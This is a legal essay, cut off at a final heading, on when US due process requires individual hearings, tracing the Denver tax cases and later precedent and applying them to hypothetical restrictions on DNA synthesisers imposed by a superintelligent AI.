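# General and individual interventions by a superintelligent AI: when due process requires a hearing

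## Two Denver tax cases and the question for a superintelligence

Procedural due process is the rule in United States constitutional law that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes a person's life, liberty or property. Mainly, officials must tell the person what they intend to do and give her a chance to be heard. Courts enforce this rule for individual measures, which lawyers call adjudicative. These are measures against particular people on grounds found to apply to each of them. Courts generally do not enforce it for general measures, which lawyers call legislative. These set a rule for an open class of people without deciding facts about any one of them. For example, a city must give a restaurant owner a hearing if it revokes her licence because of a dirty kitchen, but not if it bans gas stoves in all restaurants, even if the ban puts some of them out of business.

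The distinction between general and individual interventions goes back to two Supreme Court decisions on Denver property taxes, from 1908 and 1915. The judges who drew it had city councils and tax boards in mind. A superintelligence, meaning here an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks and has the power to impose decisions on people, could also act in both ways. It could order one person to stop what she is doing, or change the conditions under which whole populations live. The judges gave reasons for the distinction, and checking whether those reasons apply to a superintelligence helps us judge whether the line would still be in the right place.

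### What the clauses require

The phrase "due process of law" appears twice in the Constitution. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Due Process of Law* (2025), James Madison took it from New York's proposals, although Virginia's convention had preferred the older phrase "the law of the land". The states ratified it in 1791 as part of the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the Civil War, put the same limit on the states, providing that none may "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". According to Eberle's *Procedural Due Process*, the phrase by then had a settled core of notice, an opportunity to be heard, and a neutral decision-maker. That core has hardly changed since. The Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), a chapter of the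 official commentary on the Constitution, lists notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal.

A person can claim these protections only if she faces a deprivation, meaning the loss of life, liberty or property. Property includes land and goods, and liberty includes freedom from confinement. From the 1960s on, the Court also protected benefits that a person has a legal claim to keep, such as welfare payments, a driver's licence and a place in a public school. Wanting a benefit does not create such a claim. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a public university had let a teacher's one-year contract run out, and the Court held that he had no claim to a second year and so no right to a hearing.

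Two cases on lists of names show when labeling a person requires a hearing. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Court struck down a scheme that let officials label someone an "excessive drinker" without a hearing and so bar that person from obtaining alcohol. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police had sent shopkeepers a list of "active shoplifters" that included the plaintiff's name and photograph, also without a hearing. He lost because damage to his reputation alone did not amount to a deprivation, whereas people labeled under the Wisconsin scheme had also lost the right to buy liquor like everybody else.

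Notice has to be a real attempt to reach people, early enough and clear enough for them to act on it. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), a state sent an owner a certified letter warning that it would sell his property for unpaid tax. The post office returned the letter unclaimed, and the Court held that the state should have tried another way to reach him.

A hearing can be anything from a trial with witnesses to a short conversation. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much a better one would help, and how much the better one would burden the government. People on welfare must get a hearing before their payments stop, because they may otherwise go without food or shelter, while people on disability benefits can be heard afterwards. In real emergencies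 officials may act first and hear the person later, as when they seize contaminated food. An AI with the job of preventing epidemics would have obvious reasons to invoke that exception.

None of this keeps the government from getting its way in the end. The Court has described the rules as protection "not from the deprivation, but from the mistaken or unjustified deprivation". An official who gives notice, listens and gets the facts right may then take the licence. (Other constitutional limits, which lawyers call substantive, govern what government may do at all, however fair its procedure.)

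### Londoner: a bill for each lot

Around 1900, Denver's charter let the city pave a street and charge the cost to the owners whose land specially benefited. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908) concerned one such project, the Eighth Avenue Paving District. The order of events mattered to the result.

To begin the process, owners of a majority of the street frontage had to sign a petition. The board of public works then drew up the specifications, marked out the district and estimated the charge for each lot, and the city council passed an ordinance authorising the work. Nobody owed anything yet. After the paving was finished, the board added up the cost, including six percent for collection and incidentals, and divided it among the lots. The city clerk published a notice in the newspaper. Owners could file written complaints within thirty days, and the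 council would hear and decide them before charging anyone.

A group of owners responded to the city with a paper, dated January 13, 1900, that listed eleven objections. Several were sweeping. The owners argued, for example, that the charter was unconstitutional, that the petition had never had enough signatures, and that the contractor had not finished the job. In the third objection, they instead claimed that individual lots had gained less from the paving than the board was charging for them, and that lots with equal bills had not gained equally.

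The council met in a special session without telling the owners, heard nobody, and confirmed the board's figures. It stated in its resolution that people had objected only to the city's right to charge them, and not to how the board had divided the cost. This was wrong, since the third objection clearly disputed the division, and the owners' lawyer could probably have corrected the mistake in a few minutes. The council then enacted the charges.

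Justice William Moody, writing for the majority, found no constitutional fault in the earlier steps. The city could decide to pave without hearing the landowners. The council could even make a final decision, without notice, on whether enough of them had signed the petition, although the trial court had found that they had not. Moody reasoned that the legislature could have authorised paving without any petition.

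The division of the bill was different, because when a legislature leaves a subordinate body to determine "whether, in what amount, and upon whom" to levy a tax, the taxpayer must have an opportunity to be heard before the amount becomes final. Moody held that the chance to send in a written complaint was not enough. A person entitled to a hearing must be able to support his case "by argument however brief" and, if need be, by informal proof. The need was greater here because Colorado law barred the owners from raising the same objections in court, so only the council could hear them. The Court declared the assessment void. Chief Justice Melville Fuller and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented without giving reasons.

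The owners' loss in *Londoner* is as instructive as their win, which is what people usually cite the case for. In a single proceeding about one street, the owners had no right to be heard on whether the city should pave it, but they had a full right to be heard on how much the city should charge for each lot.

### Bi-Metallic: forty percent on everyone

Seven years later, Holmes had the chance to define the scope of *Londoner*. A property tax is a rate multiplied by a valuation, so raising either one raises the owner's bill. Two state bodies, the Board of Equalization and the Tax Commission, ordered that the valuation of all taxable property in Denver be raised by forty percent. Such boards exist because local assessors may undervalue property across a whole county, which shifts the burden of state taxes to other counties. The Bi-Metallic Investment Company, which owned real estate in the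 city, sued to stop the order, arguing that it had had no opportunity to be heard.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), Holmes assumed the facts least favorable to the state. On that assumption, neither the company, the city's assessor, nor any representative of Denver had a chance to speak, though they knew when the boards met because the law fixed the date. He admitted that the order could be unjust. Suppose two houses are each worth $10,000, and the assessor has valued one at $5,000, as he does with most of the city, and the other at its full $10,000. After the increase, they are assessed at $7,000 and $14,000, so the second owner pays tax on $4,000 more than the house is worth.

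Holmes answered that if the second owner's valuation was out of line with his neighbours', he could have protested and appealed when the assessor set it. The Court could therefore treat all owners in the county as being in the same position. The remaining question was whether everyone has a right to be heard on a matter "in which all are equally concerned".

Justice Holmes thought the taxpayers had no right to individual hearings. He wrote that it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in a rule that applies to more than a few people, and that the Constitution does not require government by town meeting. Legislatures pass statutes that hurt people, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without hearing them first. Those people are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". Holmes added that if the state had doubled the tax rate, no one would have claimed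 that each taxpayer must first have a hearing. Raising everyone's valuation has much the same effect, because at an unchanged rate a forty percent higher valuation means forty percent more tax.

Holmes distinguished *Londoner* rather than overruling it. The paving case had involved a relatively small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds", while the forty percent order set only a principle for all the assessments in a county.

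The opinion is persuasive on its facts, but it combines two independent arguments. One is that hearings are impracticable, which would excuse a government from holding them even when the people affected have no vote. The other is that political power protects people, which it would do even if hearings were easy to hold. Holmes did not say which argument decided the case or whether either would be enough alone, and he did not have to, because both applied in Denver.

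Zoldan (2023), in *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing*, collects five standard reasons for treating the two Denver cases differently: the kind of fact in dispute (facts about particular parties in one case, general facts bearing on policy in the other), voters' political control over general rules, the burden of hearing everybody, the legislative character of the act, and the protection of individuals against targeting by officials. Zoldan doubts that any of the five fully explains the two cases. Courts came to treat them as a pair only after the Supreme Court returned to them in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973).

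### Whom the doctrine binds

Both due process clauses limit only government. The reference article *State Action Doctrine* states that the Constitution applies to governments and their officials, not to private people or organisations, with the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery as the only exception. A shop that turns a customer away or a software company that closes an account may break a statute or a contract, but it does not violate due process.

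Lawyers call the necessary link to government "state action", and the term covers the federal government too. The link does not require formal employment or lawful orders. The Constitution Annotated describes cases in which officials counted as the state even though they were breaking the state's own law, and cases in which private people counted because the state had given them its authority. In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), a guard at a private amusement park was also a deputy sheriff, so he could not enforce his employer's policy of racial exclusion. Courts have no formula for the cases in between and decide them on their facts. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a city manager who deleted comments from his Facebook page. According to the Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’*, one of the Court's conditions for state action was that the official had actual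 authority to act for the government.

If a government authorises an AI to issue binding orders in the official's place, due process should apply to those orders directly. In an 1880 case about equal protection and jury selection, the Court held that a state's action counts "by whatever instruments or in whatever modes" the state takes it, and it is hard to see why software would not be an instrument. In practice, a court would direct its order at the agency or officials responsible for the system.

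If a company runs an AI on its own account and the AI refuses to sell a chemist a machine, the chemist has no due process claim unless the government has lent the company its power. An AI that acts on its own initiative and answers to no government is entirely outside the doctrine, and may also be beyond the reach of any court that wanted to enforce it. For private and self-directed systems, then, the Denver cases are only a model of fair treatment. Designers could build in that model, or legislators could require it, but they would need to know which parts are worth copying. That depends much more on the reasons for the two decisions than on who won.

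No court has ruled on a superintelligence. Even for a system under government authority, the claim that due process applies is an inference from cases about human officials, though a fairly safe one.

### Four test cases

To focus on procedure rather than on who is bound by due process, suppose that a government has authorised an AI to prevent engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a disease that someone has deliberately created or altered. One risk comes from benchtop DNA synthesisers, machines that assemble DNA in the user's own laboratory from a sequence on a computer. Researchers use them for ordinary work, but someone might also use one to make pieces of a dangerous virus without placing an order that a supplier could check. The AI can respond in at least four ways.

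The AI bars one named biologist from buying DNA synthesis equipment because of her conduct. It may have concluded from her purchase records that she was collecting fragments of a restricted virus. She might reply that a colleague used her account, or that the fragments belong to an approved vaccine project. Her case is close to that of the excessive drinkers in *Constantineau*, because in both a person is labeled dangerous and loses a right to buy something that others can still buy. She should get notice and a hearing. If the danger is imminent, the order may come first, but she must still have a hearing afterward.

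Under the equipment ban, the AI bars everyone from owning a benchtop synthesiser. It makes no finding about any owner, and on Holmes's reasoning it owes none of them a hearing. Yet the ban is at least as bad for the biologist as the order, because she still cannot buy a machine, and if she already has one she must give it up, which is a loss of property. Every other owner in the country must give theirs up too.

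In the **foreseen ban**, the AI bans only machines above a certain technical limit, knowing that just twelve laboratories own one and which laboratories they are. The rule names nobody and would apply to a thirteenth laboratory if it bought such a machine. But the AI knew whom the ban would affect when it chose the limit, much as Denver's council had the list of lots in front of it.

Under one general policy, the AI sets a different purchase limit for each of millions of people, based on data about that person. Holmes described the owners in *Londoner* as few in number and said the city charged each on individual grounds. These two features went together in Denver, but the AI's policy has only the second, since it treats millions of people on individual grounds.

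Current American law gives the clearest protection to the biologist under the laboratory order and the weakest to the owners under the equipment ban, although the ban affects far more people and may take more from each. Should people receive less process when a superintelligence imposes a sweeping measure than when it targets them individually?

For a tax board, the answer was a reasonable yes. The board could not have listened to all of Denver, voters had some remote power over it, and it had not looked into the circumstances of any particular lot. A superintelligence might be able to consider a million people's objections in an afternoon. It might be impossible for any electorate to remove, and it might know every owner's circumstances before it wrote the rule. Summaries of *Bi-Metallic* also tend to omit that each Denver owner had had an earlier opportunity to contest their own valuation.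 Holmes relied on this when he treated the owners as standing alike. The owner of a synthesiser would have had no such opportunity before the ban.

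## How courts tell a general measure from an individual one

If a court finds that a measure is individual, it goes on to decide how much process the person is due, using the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. If it finds that the measure is general, it usually stops there. Holmes gave later judges only a few sentences to sort with. They have mostly worked with four questions:

1. How many people does the measure affect?
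2. Could officials have listed those people when they acted, or is it an open class that others may join?
3. Does the decision rest on facts about each person?
4. Does the measure set terms for the future, or judge what someone has already done?

Courts do not consider these in a fixed order, and often combine two of them. In *Onyx Properties v. Elbert County* (2016), a Colorado land dispute, a federal appeals court said an action may count as adjudicative when it has "a limited focus (only a few people or properties are affected)" and rests on grounds that officials assess individually. Zoldan, who quotes the passage, thinks the court was somewhat confused in applying it.

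The number of people affected is the easiest thing to check, but it is probably the least reliable guide to whether a measure is general or individual. Holmes described the *Londoner* owners as few, but Zoldan calculates from their brief that the paving district may have covered more than three miles of street. Agencies also decide enormous numbers of individual claims, such as those for Medicare reimbursements and student loans, which H2O's *Adjudication*, a chapter of an open law casebook, calls "mass justice". A woman on welfare keeps her right to contest the end of her own payments even if a million other people receive them too. Numbers are useful mainly as a clue that officials have not looked into individual cases, since they usually haven't when they act on a million people at once. That clue would be much less useful with a superintelligence, which could examine every person and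 still act on all of them at once.

Whether the class is open to new members matters more. A ban on wood stoves covers people who have not bought one yet, while an order to remove the stove at one address does not. In *Safari Club v. Zinke* (2017), which Zoldan also describes, a federal agency had barred imports of trophies from elephants killed for sport after finding that the killing did not "enhance the survival of the species". The appeals court held that the measure was general because it covered all potential imports and had no immediate legal consequences for any specific party.

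Whether a measure concerns the past or the future also helps to classify it, within limits. In *Ohio Bell Telephone v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937), a state commission had ordered a telephone company to refund charges it had already collected, and the Supreme Court held that the commission could not rely on evidence it had kept from the company. Deciding what a company owes for past years looks like a judge's work, while setting next year's price looks more like policy. But almost any order can be written to apply to the future. The laboratory order, for example, forbids the biologist's future purchases, even though it rests on a judgment about what she has already done.

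The question about individual facts matters most. It best explains the two Denver cases, since only the paving charges depended on facts about particular lots. When the other questions lead to different answers, this one usually gives the most sensible result, although courts do not always follow it.

### Boxcars

The leading modern case is about charges for borrowed freight cars. American railways used one another's cars, and a railway that was short of cars had a reason to keep the ones it borrowed. Shortages had once been a Midwestern problem at harvest time, but by the 1960s they were nationwide. In 1966 Congress allowed the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways, to add an "incentive" to the daily charge for using another company's car, so that railways would return cars sooner and buy more of their own.

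The Commission spent more than three years on this. It held hearings with witnesses but dropped that proceeding in 1967 for lack of reliable data. It then ordered railways to report the supply of cars and the demand for them at sample stations during 1968. At a conference that April, its staff discussed the method with representatives of twenty railways, who left with the impression that hearings would follow. In 1969 a Senate subcommittee complained that the Commission was holding too many hearings and doing too little.

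That December the Commission published a draft schedule of extra charges for standard boxcars, to apply from September to February each year. The extra charge for a car no more than five years old was $5.19 a day if the car had cost about $16,000 and $12.98 if it had cost about $40,000. Railways had sixty days to respond in writing, and any that wanted an oral hearing had to explain why it needed one and what evidence it would bring.

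Two railways that asked for a hearing later went to court. Seaboard said the charges would cost it $1.8 million. Florida East Coast attacked the statistics, arguing that the Commission had counted a car as missing whenever it failed to arrive on the day the shipper wanted it, even if the shipper had asked at the last minute. It also said it should not have to pay because many freight trips ended on its lines, which left it with more standard boxcars than it needed. The Commission refused the hearing, changed some details and adopted the charges in April 1970. A federal trial court set the charges aside.

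In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to two to reverse. Most of Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion deals with statutes. The Interstate Commerce Act let the Commission act "after hearing", and he held that an exchange of written statements met that requirement for a rule of this kind. The railways had made no constitutional claim, so his discussion of the Denver cases is an explanation of the law and not, strictly, a ruling on due process, though judges and scholars have relied on it ever since.

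He considered the order general because its charges applied to every railway under the Act and the Commission had not singled out any railway for its own circumstances. The Commission had relied on facts, but it used them to form a policy that applied only to the future. He thought the order was still general even though it would hurt some railways more than others.

The Commission could have named every railway it was about to charge, so a known list of affected parties does not by itself make a measure individual. Florida East Coast's plea that it already had too many boxcars is harder to dismiss, since that was a fact about one company and the company knew it best. Rehnquist cited the plea in support of his conclusion, because the railway was complaining that the Commission had not treated it separately. On this approach, a court looks at the facts an agency used, not those it perhaps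 should have used. An agency can therefore avoid having to hear about the differences between people by ignoring them. This may be tolerable for boxcar charges, but it is a large loophole in a doctrine that is supposed to protect people from mistakes.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, disagreed. He argued that the charges were at least partly adjudicatory because they created a new debt and fixed what one railway owed another for the use of its cars. He accused the majority of "easy categorization and pigeonholing". He had a point, because a charge of $5.19 a day does look like a bill, but the schedule set only a price. It left for later how many cars a given railway had kept, for how many days, and whether a particular car was five or six years old. A railway that disputed those facts would have had an ordinary individual case.

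### One smelter and one tract of land

A rule that names nobody can still affect only one party. Anaconda, a copper company, ran a smelter in Deer Lodge County, Montana. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit of 7,040 pounds of sulphur oxides an hour for the county. The smelter was emitting about 64,000 pounds an hour and was the only significant source there, so everyone accepted that the limit would apply to Anaconda alone. The company was preparing to cut its emissions to 50,000 pounds and said the EPA's figure was neither technically nor economically feasible. It asked for a trial-type hearing, with the power to summon and cross-examine witnesses. The EPA offered a public hearing at which anyone could speak.

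In *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado sided with the company. The EPA's limit applied only to Anaconda's operations and, in the judge's view, rested solely on adjudicative facts, meaning facts about the particular party. The court also recorded testimony that the EPA had calculated the limit entirely from a single 24-hour air sample. The company wanted to question someone about that sample.

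In *Anaconda Company v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the Tenth Circuit appeals court reversed the trial judge's decision. It held that the judge should not have taken the case, because the limit was still only a proposal and Congress had sent such disputes to a different court. It also found no violation of due process. The appeals judges wrote that it was "not conclusive" that Anaconda alone was involved, because many other interested people were affected and had a right to be heard. The company had spoken at the public hearing and could submit more material for 75 days afterwards.

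This view of due process carries less weight than a full holding because of the ruling on jurisdiction, and the reason given for it is not very convincing. People who live downwind of the smelter would care just as much about its emissions if the EPA had accused Anaconda of breaking an existing limit, and nobody would deny the company a hearing on that charge because its neighbours were interested in the outcome. A better argument for the EPA would have been that it had to settle mainly general questions, such as how much sulphur in the air is safe. Even so, the link between one smokestack and one air sample is about as individual as a fact can be. Chief Judge David Lewis agreed with the result but objected to the figure, which he understood to be an arbitrary number the agency had put forward as "bait for discussion".

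A Florida dispute raised the problem in another form. In 1999 a zoning board in Miami-Dade County rezoned an 80-acre tract for its owner. A company called 75 Acres bought the land a few months later, spent over $4.65 million developing it and agreed to sell part of it for a car dealership. Prosecutors then charged a board member with taking unlawful payment for his votes on the rezoning. A county ordinance required the county manager to stop all building permits for the property once he learned of such a charge. The freeze would last until the criminal case and any appeals ended, unless the board agreed to reconsider the zoning. If it did, it might choose zoning that was worse for the owner. 75 Acres first learned of both the charge and the freeze from a memorandum dated December 28, 2000.

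The owner in *75 Acres, LLC v. Miami-Dade County* (2003) argued that the freeze was an individual measure because it applied a general policy to one property. It added that prosecutors had found facts and used their judgment in bringing the charge. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the trial court that the automatic freeze was a legislative act and that the owner had no right to individual process. The trial judge had stressed that the manager had no discretion, that nobody denied that prosecutors had filed the charge, and that the ordinance covered every property in the county even if it had affected only this one.

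This result is defensible, because on those facts a hearing before the freeze would have had nothing to settle. Calling the freeze legislative is less satisfactory. The ordinance was general, but the manager's order named one tract and depended on the fact that a corruption charge concerned that tract's zoning. If the county had mixed up two files and frozen the wrong land, the owner would have needed an individual hearing to show the mistake, and the breadth of the ordinance would have been no reason to refuse one. It would have been cleaner to hold that the order was individual and that due process required very little when nobody disputed the only relevant fact.

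### "General or particular applicability"

Much of the case law on this subject concerns the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 as well as the Constitution. The Act sets the procedures that federal agencies must follow, and it too divides their binding decisions into two kinds, rules and orders. A "rule" is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An "order" is the final outcome of any other matter, including licensing, and "adjudication" is the process for making one.

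Because of the words "or particular," the Act's definition of a rule, read literally, covers the laboratory order, which applies to one person, has future effect and carries out a policy of preventing pandemics. Since the Act defines an order as the outcome of something other than rulemaking, the biologist's case would not be an adjudication. Under the Constitution, however, barring a named woman from buying equipment because of her purchase records is clearly an individual measure.

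Courts mostly don't read the words literally. According to Zoldan, they also apply the distinction from the Denver cases to the statute, "in tension with the text". A history of the drafting treats the words "or particular" as a mistake. H2O's *The Rulemaking/Adjudication Distinction* reports that many people consider the definition incoherent, and that the American Bar Association's administrative law section recommended in 2016 that Congress reform it.

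Under the Constitution, people usually want a court to call a measure individual, because that gives them a hearing. Under the statute, they may want it called general, because an agency adopting a general rule normally has to use notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and giving reasons. The ruling in the elephant case that the ban was general helped the hunters because the agency had skipped notice and comment. A finding that an action "was a rule" therefore does not necessarily mean that the people affected lost, since its effect depends on which law the court was applying.

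The Act also leaves agencies a good deal of choice between making a general rule and deciding individual cases. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), which H2O reprints, a union wanted to organise 25 buyers at an aircraft company in New York State. The company said that buyers were managers, whom labour law did not protect. An appeals court held that the National Labor Relations Board could change its position on buyers only by making a general rule. But the Supreme Court held that the Board could also announce a new principle while deciding one company's case, and that this might be wiser because hundreds of thousands of people worked as buyers and their duties varied widely.

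The 25 buyers and their employer could take part in that case, but buyers elsewhere could not, even though the Board might later treat them the same way. An agency can thus largely decide whether to make policy for a whole occupation in a proceeding about a few people. An AI with the same freedom would in effect choose who gets to argue with it and about what.

### Is a general measure simply legislation?

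Some lawyers skip the four questions and ask whether the agency is using legislative or judicial power. They reason that a legislature need not hold a hearing for each person before it passes a statute, so an agency should not have to hold hearings before it adopts a general rule. They think an agency should act like a court only when it decides one person's case. Holmes encouraged this reading when he compared the Colorado boards' order to a change in the tax rate by the state itself.

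Zoldan objects that agencies cannot enact statutes and do not exercise the judicial power, so a constitutional right based on comparing them to legislatures and courts would depend on a fiction. The comparison is loose in other ways. Courts often decide cases without taking evidence or hearing argument, and they sometimes announce a new principle only for the future. Legislatures occasionally pass laws about the past or about a single dispute. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let people with claims against Iran collect from its central bank. Licensing and price-setting can be classed as either legislative or judicial, and an agency may make policy and decide individual facts in the same proceeding.

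I think the objection succeeds against any attempt to use the label "legislative" as a reason for denying a hearing. The label fairly summarizes a measure that covers an open class and rests on no individual facts, but it does not explain why people under such a measure should go unheard. That explanation has to come from Holmes's two arguments, about political power and impracticability, and each has to be justified separately.

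Lawyers also disagree about why a general measure requires no hearing. Some say that due process does not cover general measures. Others say that it does, but that the legislative process already gave the people affected the process they were due. The Eleventh Circuit quoted a treatise that takes the second position. In an ordinary case the citizen loses on either view, but the difference could matter a great deal with a superintelligence. If an AI bans every benchtop synthesiser and no legislature has debated, voted on or approved the ban, then on the second view the owners have had no process, and the usual reason for rejecting their claim does not apply.

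European Union and English law draw a similar distinction to that in the United States. Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person a right to be heard before the Union's institutions take an "individual measure" that would affect her adversely, but not before they take a general one. England has no written constitution with a due process clause, but the High Court reached a similar position in *Bates v Lord Hailsham* (1972). A solicitor tried to stop a committee from changing the fees that solicitors could charge until it had consulted his professional association. The statute required the committee to consult only the Law Society, and the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, refused to add to that requirement. He held that the duty to hear people fairly does not extend to making legislation, whether by Parliament or by someone using powers Parliament has delegated.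 Three legal systems with rather different texts and histories have thus drawn much the same line, which suggests that it reflects something real about government by human officials, the only kind they have had to consider.

### Sorting the four test cases

| | People affected | Known or open class | Facts about each | Past or future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory order | One | Known | Yes, her purchases | Judges past conduct | Individual |
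| Equipment ban | All owners and would-be owners | Open | No | Future | General |
| Foreseen ban | Twelve laboratories at present | Open in form, known in fact | Depends on why the AI chose the limit | Future | Disputed |
| Individual limits | Millions | Known | Yes, each person's data | Future limits from past data | Mixed |

The laboratory order is an individual measure, and the equipment ban is a general one. An owner subject to the ban might object that her machine sits in a locked room and can make only short, harmless fragments. This may be true, and it may be a good reason for an exemption. But like Florida East Coast with its surplus boxcars, she would be asking for separate treatment under a measure that treats everyone alike, and that request did not get the railway an oral hearing.

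The foreseen ban could be general or individual, with exactly the same wording, depending on why the AI chose the technical limit. Suppose it chose the limit because machines above it can assemble long stretches of a viral genome. The ban then rests on a fact about machines and is general, even though the AI knew which twelve laboratories would lose theirs. Now suppose the AI reviewed the twelve laboratories' safety records, thought them careless, and looked for a limit that would catch them all. The ban then rests on facts about each laboratory, and each should be able to respond. A court could distinguish these cases only if it could find out how the AI had reached its decision. Precedent would not settle the matter. The government would cite *Anaconda*, and the laboratories would cite *Harris v. County of Riverside* (1990), in which an appeals court required a hearing because officials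 knew that their zoning change would defeat one owner's plans.

The individual limits are hard to classify for a different reason. They apply to many people, as a statute does, but each limit rests on facts about one person, as a verdict does. Danielle Citron, a law professor whom Zoldan cites, wrote in 2008 that automated systems resist the traditional classification. *Londoner* suggests separating the policy's general rules from their application to each person, as the Court there separated the decision to pave from the bill for each lot. A chemist would have no right to a hearing on whether purchase limits are a good idea or on how the formula weighs a person's past orders, but she would have a right to show that the AI had attributed another chemist's orders to her.

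The AI's operators might cite *75 Acres* to argue that the formula runs automatically and leaves nobody any discretion. But the owner in that case did not deny that prosecutors had filed the charge, whereas the chemist denies that the orders were hers. If the formula uses someone else's data, it will give her the wrong limit every time it runs.

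## What an individual hearing adds and what it costs

The most obvious reason to hear the chemist whose purchase limit is based on another person's orders is that she can tell the AI something it does not know. Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote a leading treatise on American administrative law, used this reason to explain the two Denver cases. Holmes gave the most obvious reason not to hear everyone, which is that government could not get its work done. Both reasons depend on the official's limits. The first would not apply to an official who already knew every relevant fact, and the second would not apply to one who could hear a million people in a day.

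### Facts about people and facts about the world

As Zoldan recounts, Davis defended the results of both cases in 1942, long before courts treated them as a pair. He later explained the results by the kind of fact in dispute. Adjudicative facts are about the parties (who did what, when, how and with what motive) and are roughly the facts that go to a jury. Legislative facts are general facts that help officials decide what the law or policy should be. For example, how much one lot gained from new paving is an adjudicative fact, and how far Denver's valuations lag behind those of other counties is a legislative one.

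People usually know more about their own affairs than anyone else, so they are well placed to answer or explain evidence about them. They have no such advantage with general facts, which an agency's staff often know better. Davis concluded that a hearing helps a great deal when a decision depends on adjudicative facts and much less when it depends on legislative ones. The owners in *Londoner* had made a similar argument in their Supreme Court brief, calling the issue "a question of the purest fact".

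Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, thought Davis's argument was circular. Davis had at one point described adjudicative facts as those that officials ordinarily should not settle without letting the parties see and answer the evidence against them. The claim that adjudicative facts call for a hearing then only restates the definition. Friendly was right about that description, but Davis's argument doesn't need it. We can ask whether a fact concerns a particular person, and whether she knows it better than the official does, without first deciding who deserves a hearing. The argument then depends on her knowing such facts better than the official, which was true with Denver's city council but may not be with a superintelligence.

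Davis admitted that the two kinds of fact are sometimes impossible to tell apart. Edward Rubin, another law professor, pointed out that officials also make choices without relying on facts, and Davis's distinction gives no guidance on those choices.

### Two houses

Zoldan objects instead that the taxpayers in *Bi-Metallic* also knew things about their own property that bore on the result. Suppose the assessor has valued a $10,000 cottage and a $14,000 brick house at $10,000 each. A forty percent increase raises both valuations to $14,000. The figure for the brick house is now correct, but the owner of the cottage pays tax on $4,000 of value that does not exist. He knows what his cottage is worth, but the state boards do not, because they looked at no particular house. If the boards wanted accurate valuations, his evidence was as relevant as any from the owners on Eighth Avenue.

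No other percentage would have corrected both valuations. The two houses are worth $24,000 together and the assessor valued them at $20,000, so a twenty percent increase would make the total right. But each house would then be valued at $12,000, which is $2,000 too much for the cottage and $2,000 too little for the brick house. A uniform increase makes every valuation accurate only if the assessor has undervalued every house by the same proportion.

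Hearings would have corrected only the valuations that were too high, because people come to hearings about the errors that hurt them. After the forty percent increase, the owner of the cottage could prove his case and have his valuation returned to $10,000, and both houses would then be valued correctly. After a twenty percent increase he could do the same, but the owner of the brick house would keep quiet about the $2,000 of value on which he was paying no tax.

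Davis could reply that the boards were estimating how far Denver as a whole had fallen behind, not valuing individual houses, and that the price of one cottage is almost no evidence of that. This explains why they could choose forty percent without consulting the owner, but not why they could apply it to him without letting him show that it was wrong for his cottage. Holmes relied here on the owner's earlier chance to challenge the assessor. But the assessor had valued the cottage correctly, so the owner would have had to complain that his neighbours were paying too little.

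### The hotel maid and the job market

When deciding disability claims, officials can settle general facts once and still hear each claimant about their own circumstances. Federal law gives disability benefits only to people who cannot do their old job or, considering their age, education and experience, any other substantial work in the national economy. Officials therefore need to know what the claimant can still do and what jobs exist.

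Until 1978, an expert usually testified about jobs at each hearing, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The Secretary of Health and Human Services then published guidelines to replace the experts. The guidelines are a grid that shows whether suitable jobs exist in significant numbers for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

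Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, applied for benefits in 1979. An administrative law judge, the agency's hearing officer, found that she was 52, had a limited education and could still do "light work". According to the grid, jobs existed for such a person, so he turned her down. A federal appeals court reversed his decision because nobody had named particular jobs, so she had no real chance to show that she could not do them.

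In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of the grid. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the agency had to determine Campbell's abilities from evidence at a hearing, but that it could determine the number and types of jobs in the economy just as fairly by rule, because these were "not unique to each claimant". Claimants could also offer evidence that the grid did not describe them accurately. Of about 2.3 million disability claims filed in fiscal year 1981, more than a quarter of a million required a hearing, so it would have been very wasteful to argue about the job market every time. Powell was interpreting the Social Security Act and declined to consider Campbell's due process argument, which she had not raised in the appeals court. Still, he decided which questions needed a hearing much as Davis would have.

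This did not help Campbell much, because her hearing was poor. Justice William Brennan, who agreed that the grid was lawful, noted that light work can involve lifting twenty pounds and that one of two doctors had put her limit at ten pounds. When Campbell mentioned that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, the judge did not ask about it. He remarked that she had stood up several times during the hearing. Justice Thurgood Marshall added that she had no lawyer and that the judge never told her what light work meant. When she applied again, the agency found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the judge had not explored.

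As Davis would have expected, Campbell knew the facts about herself better than the agency did, but she did not know which of them mattered. Her right to speak helped her much less without somebody to ask the right questions. A superintelligence could probably ask those questions well for every claimant.

### A two percent change in 16,640 households

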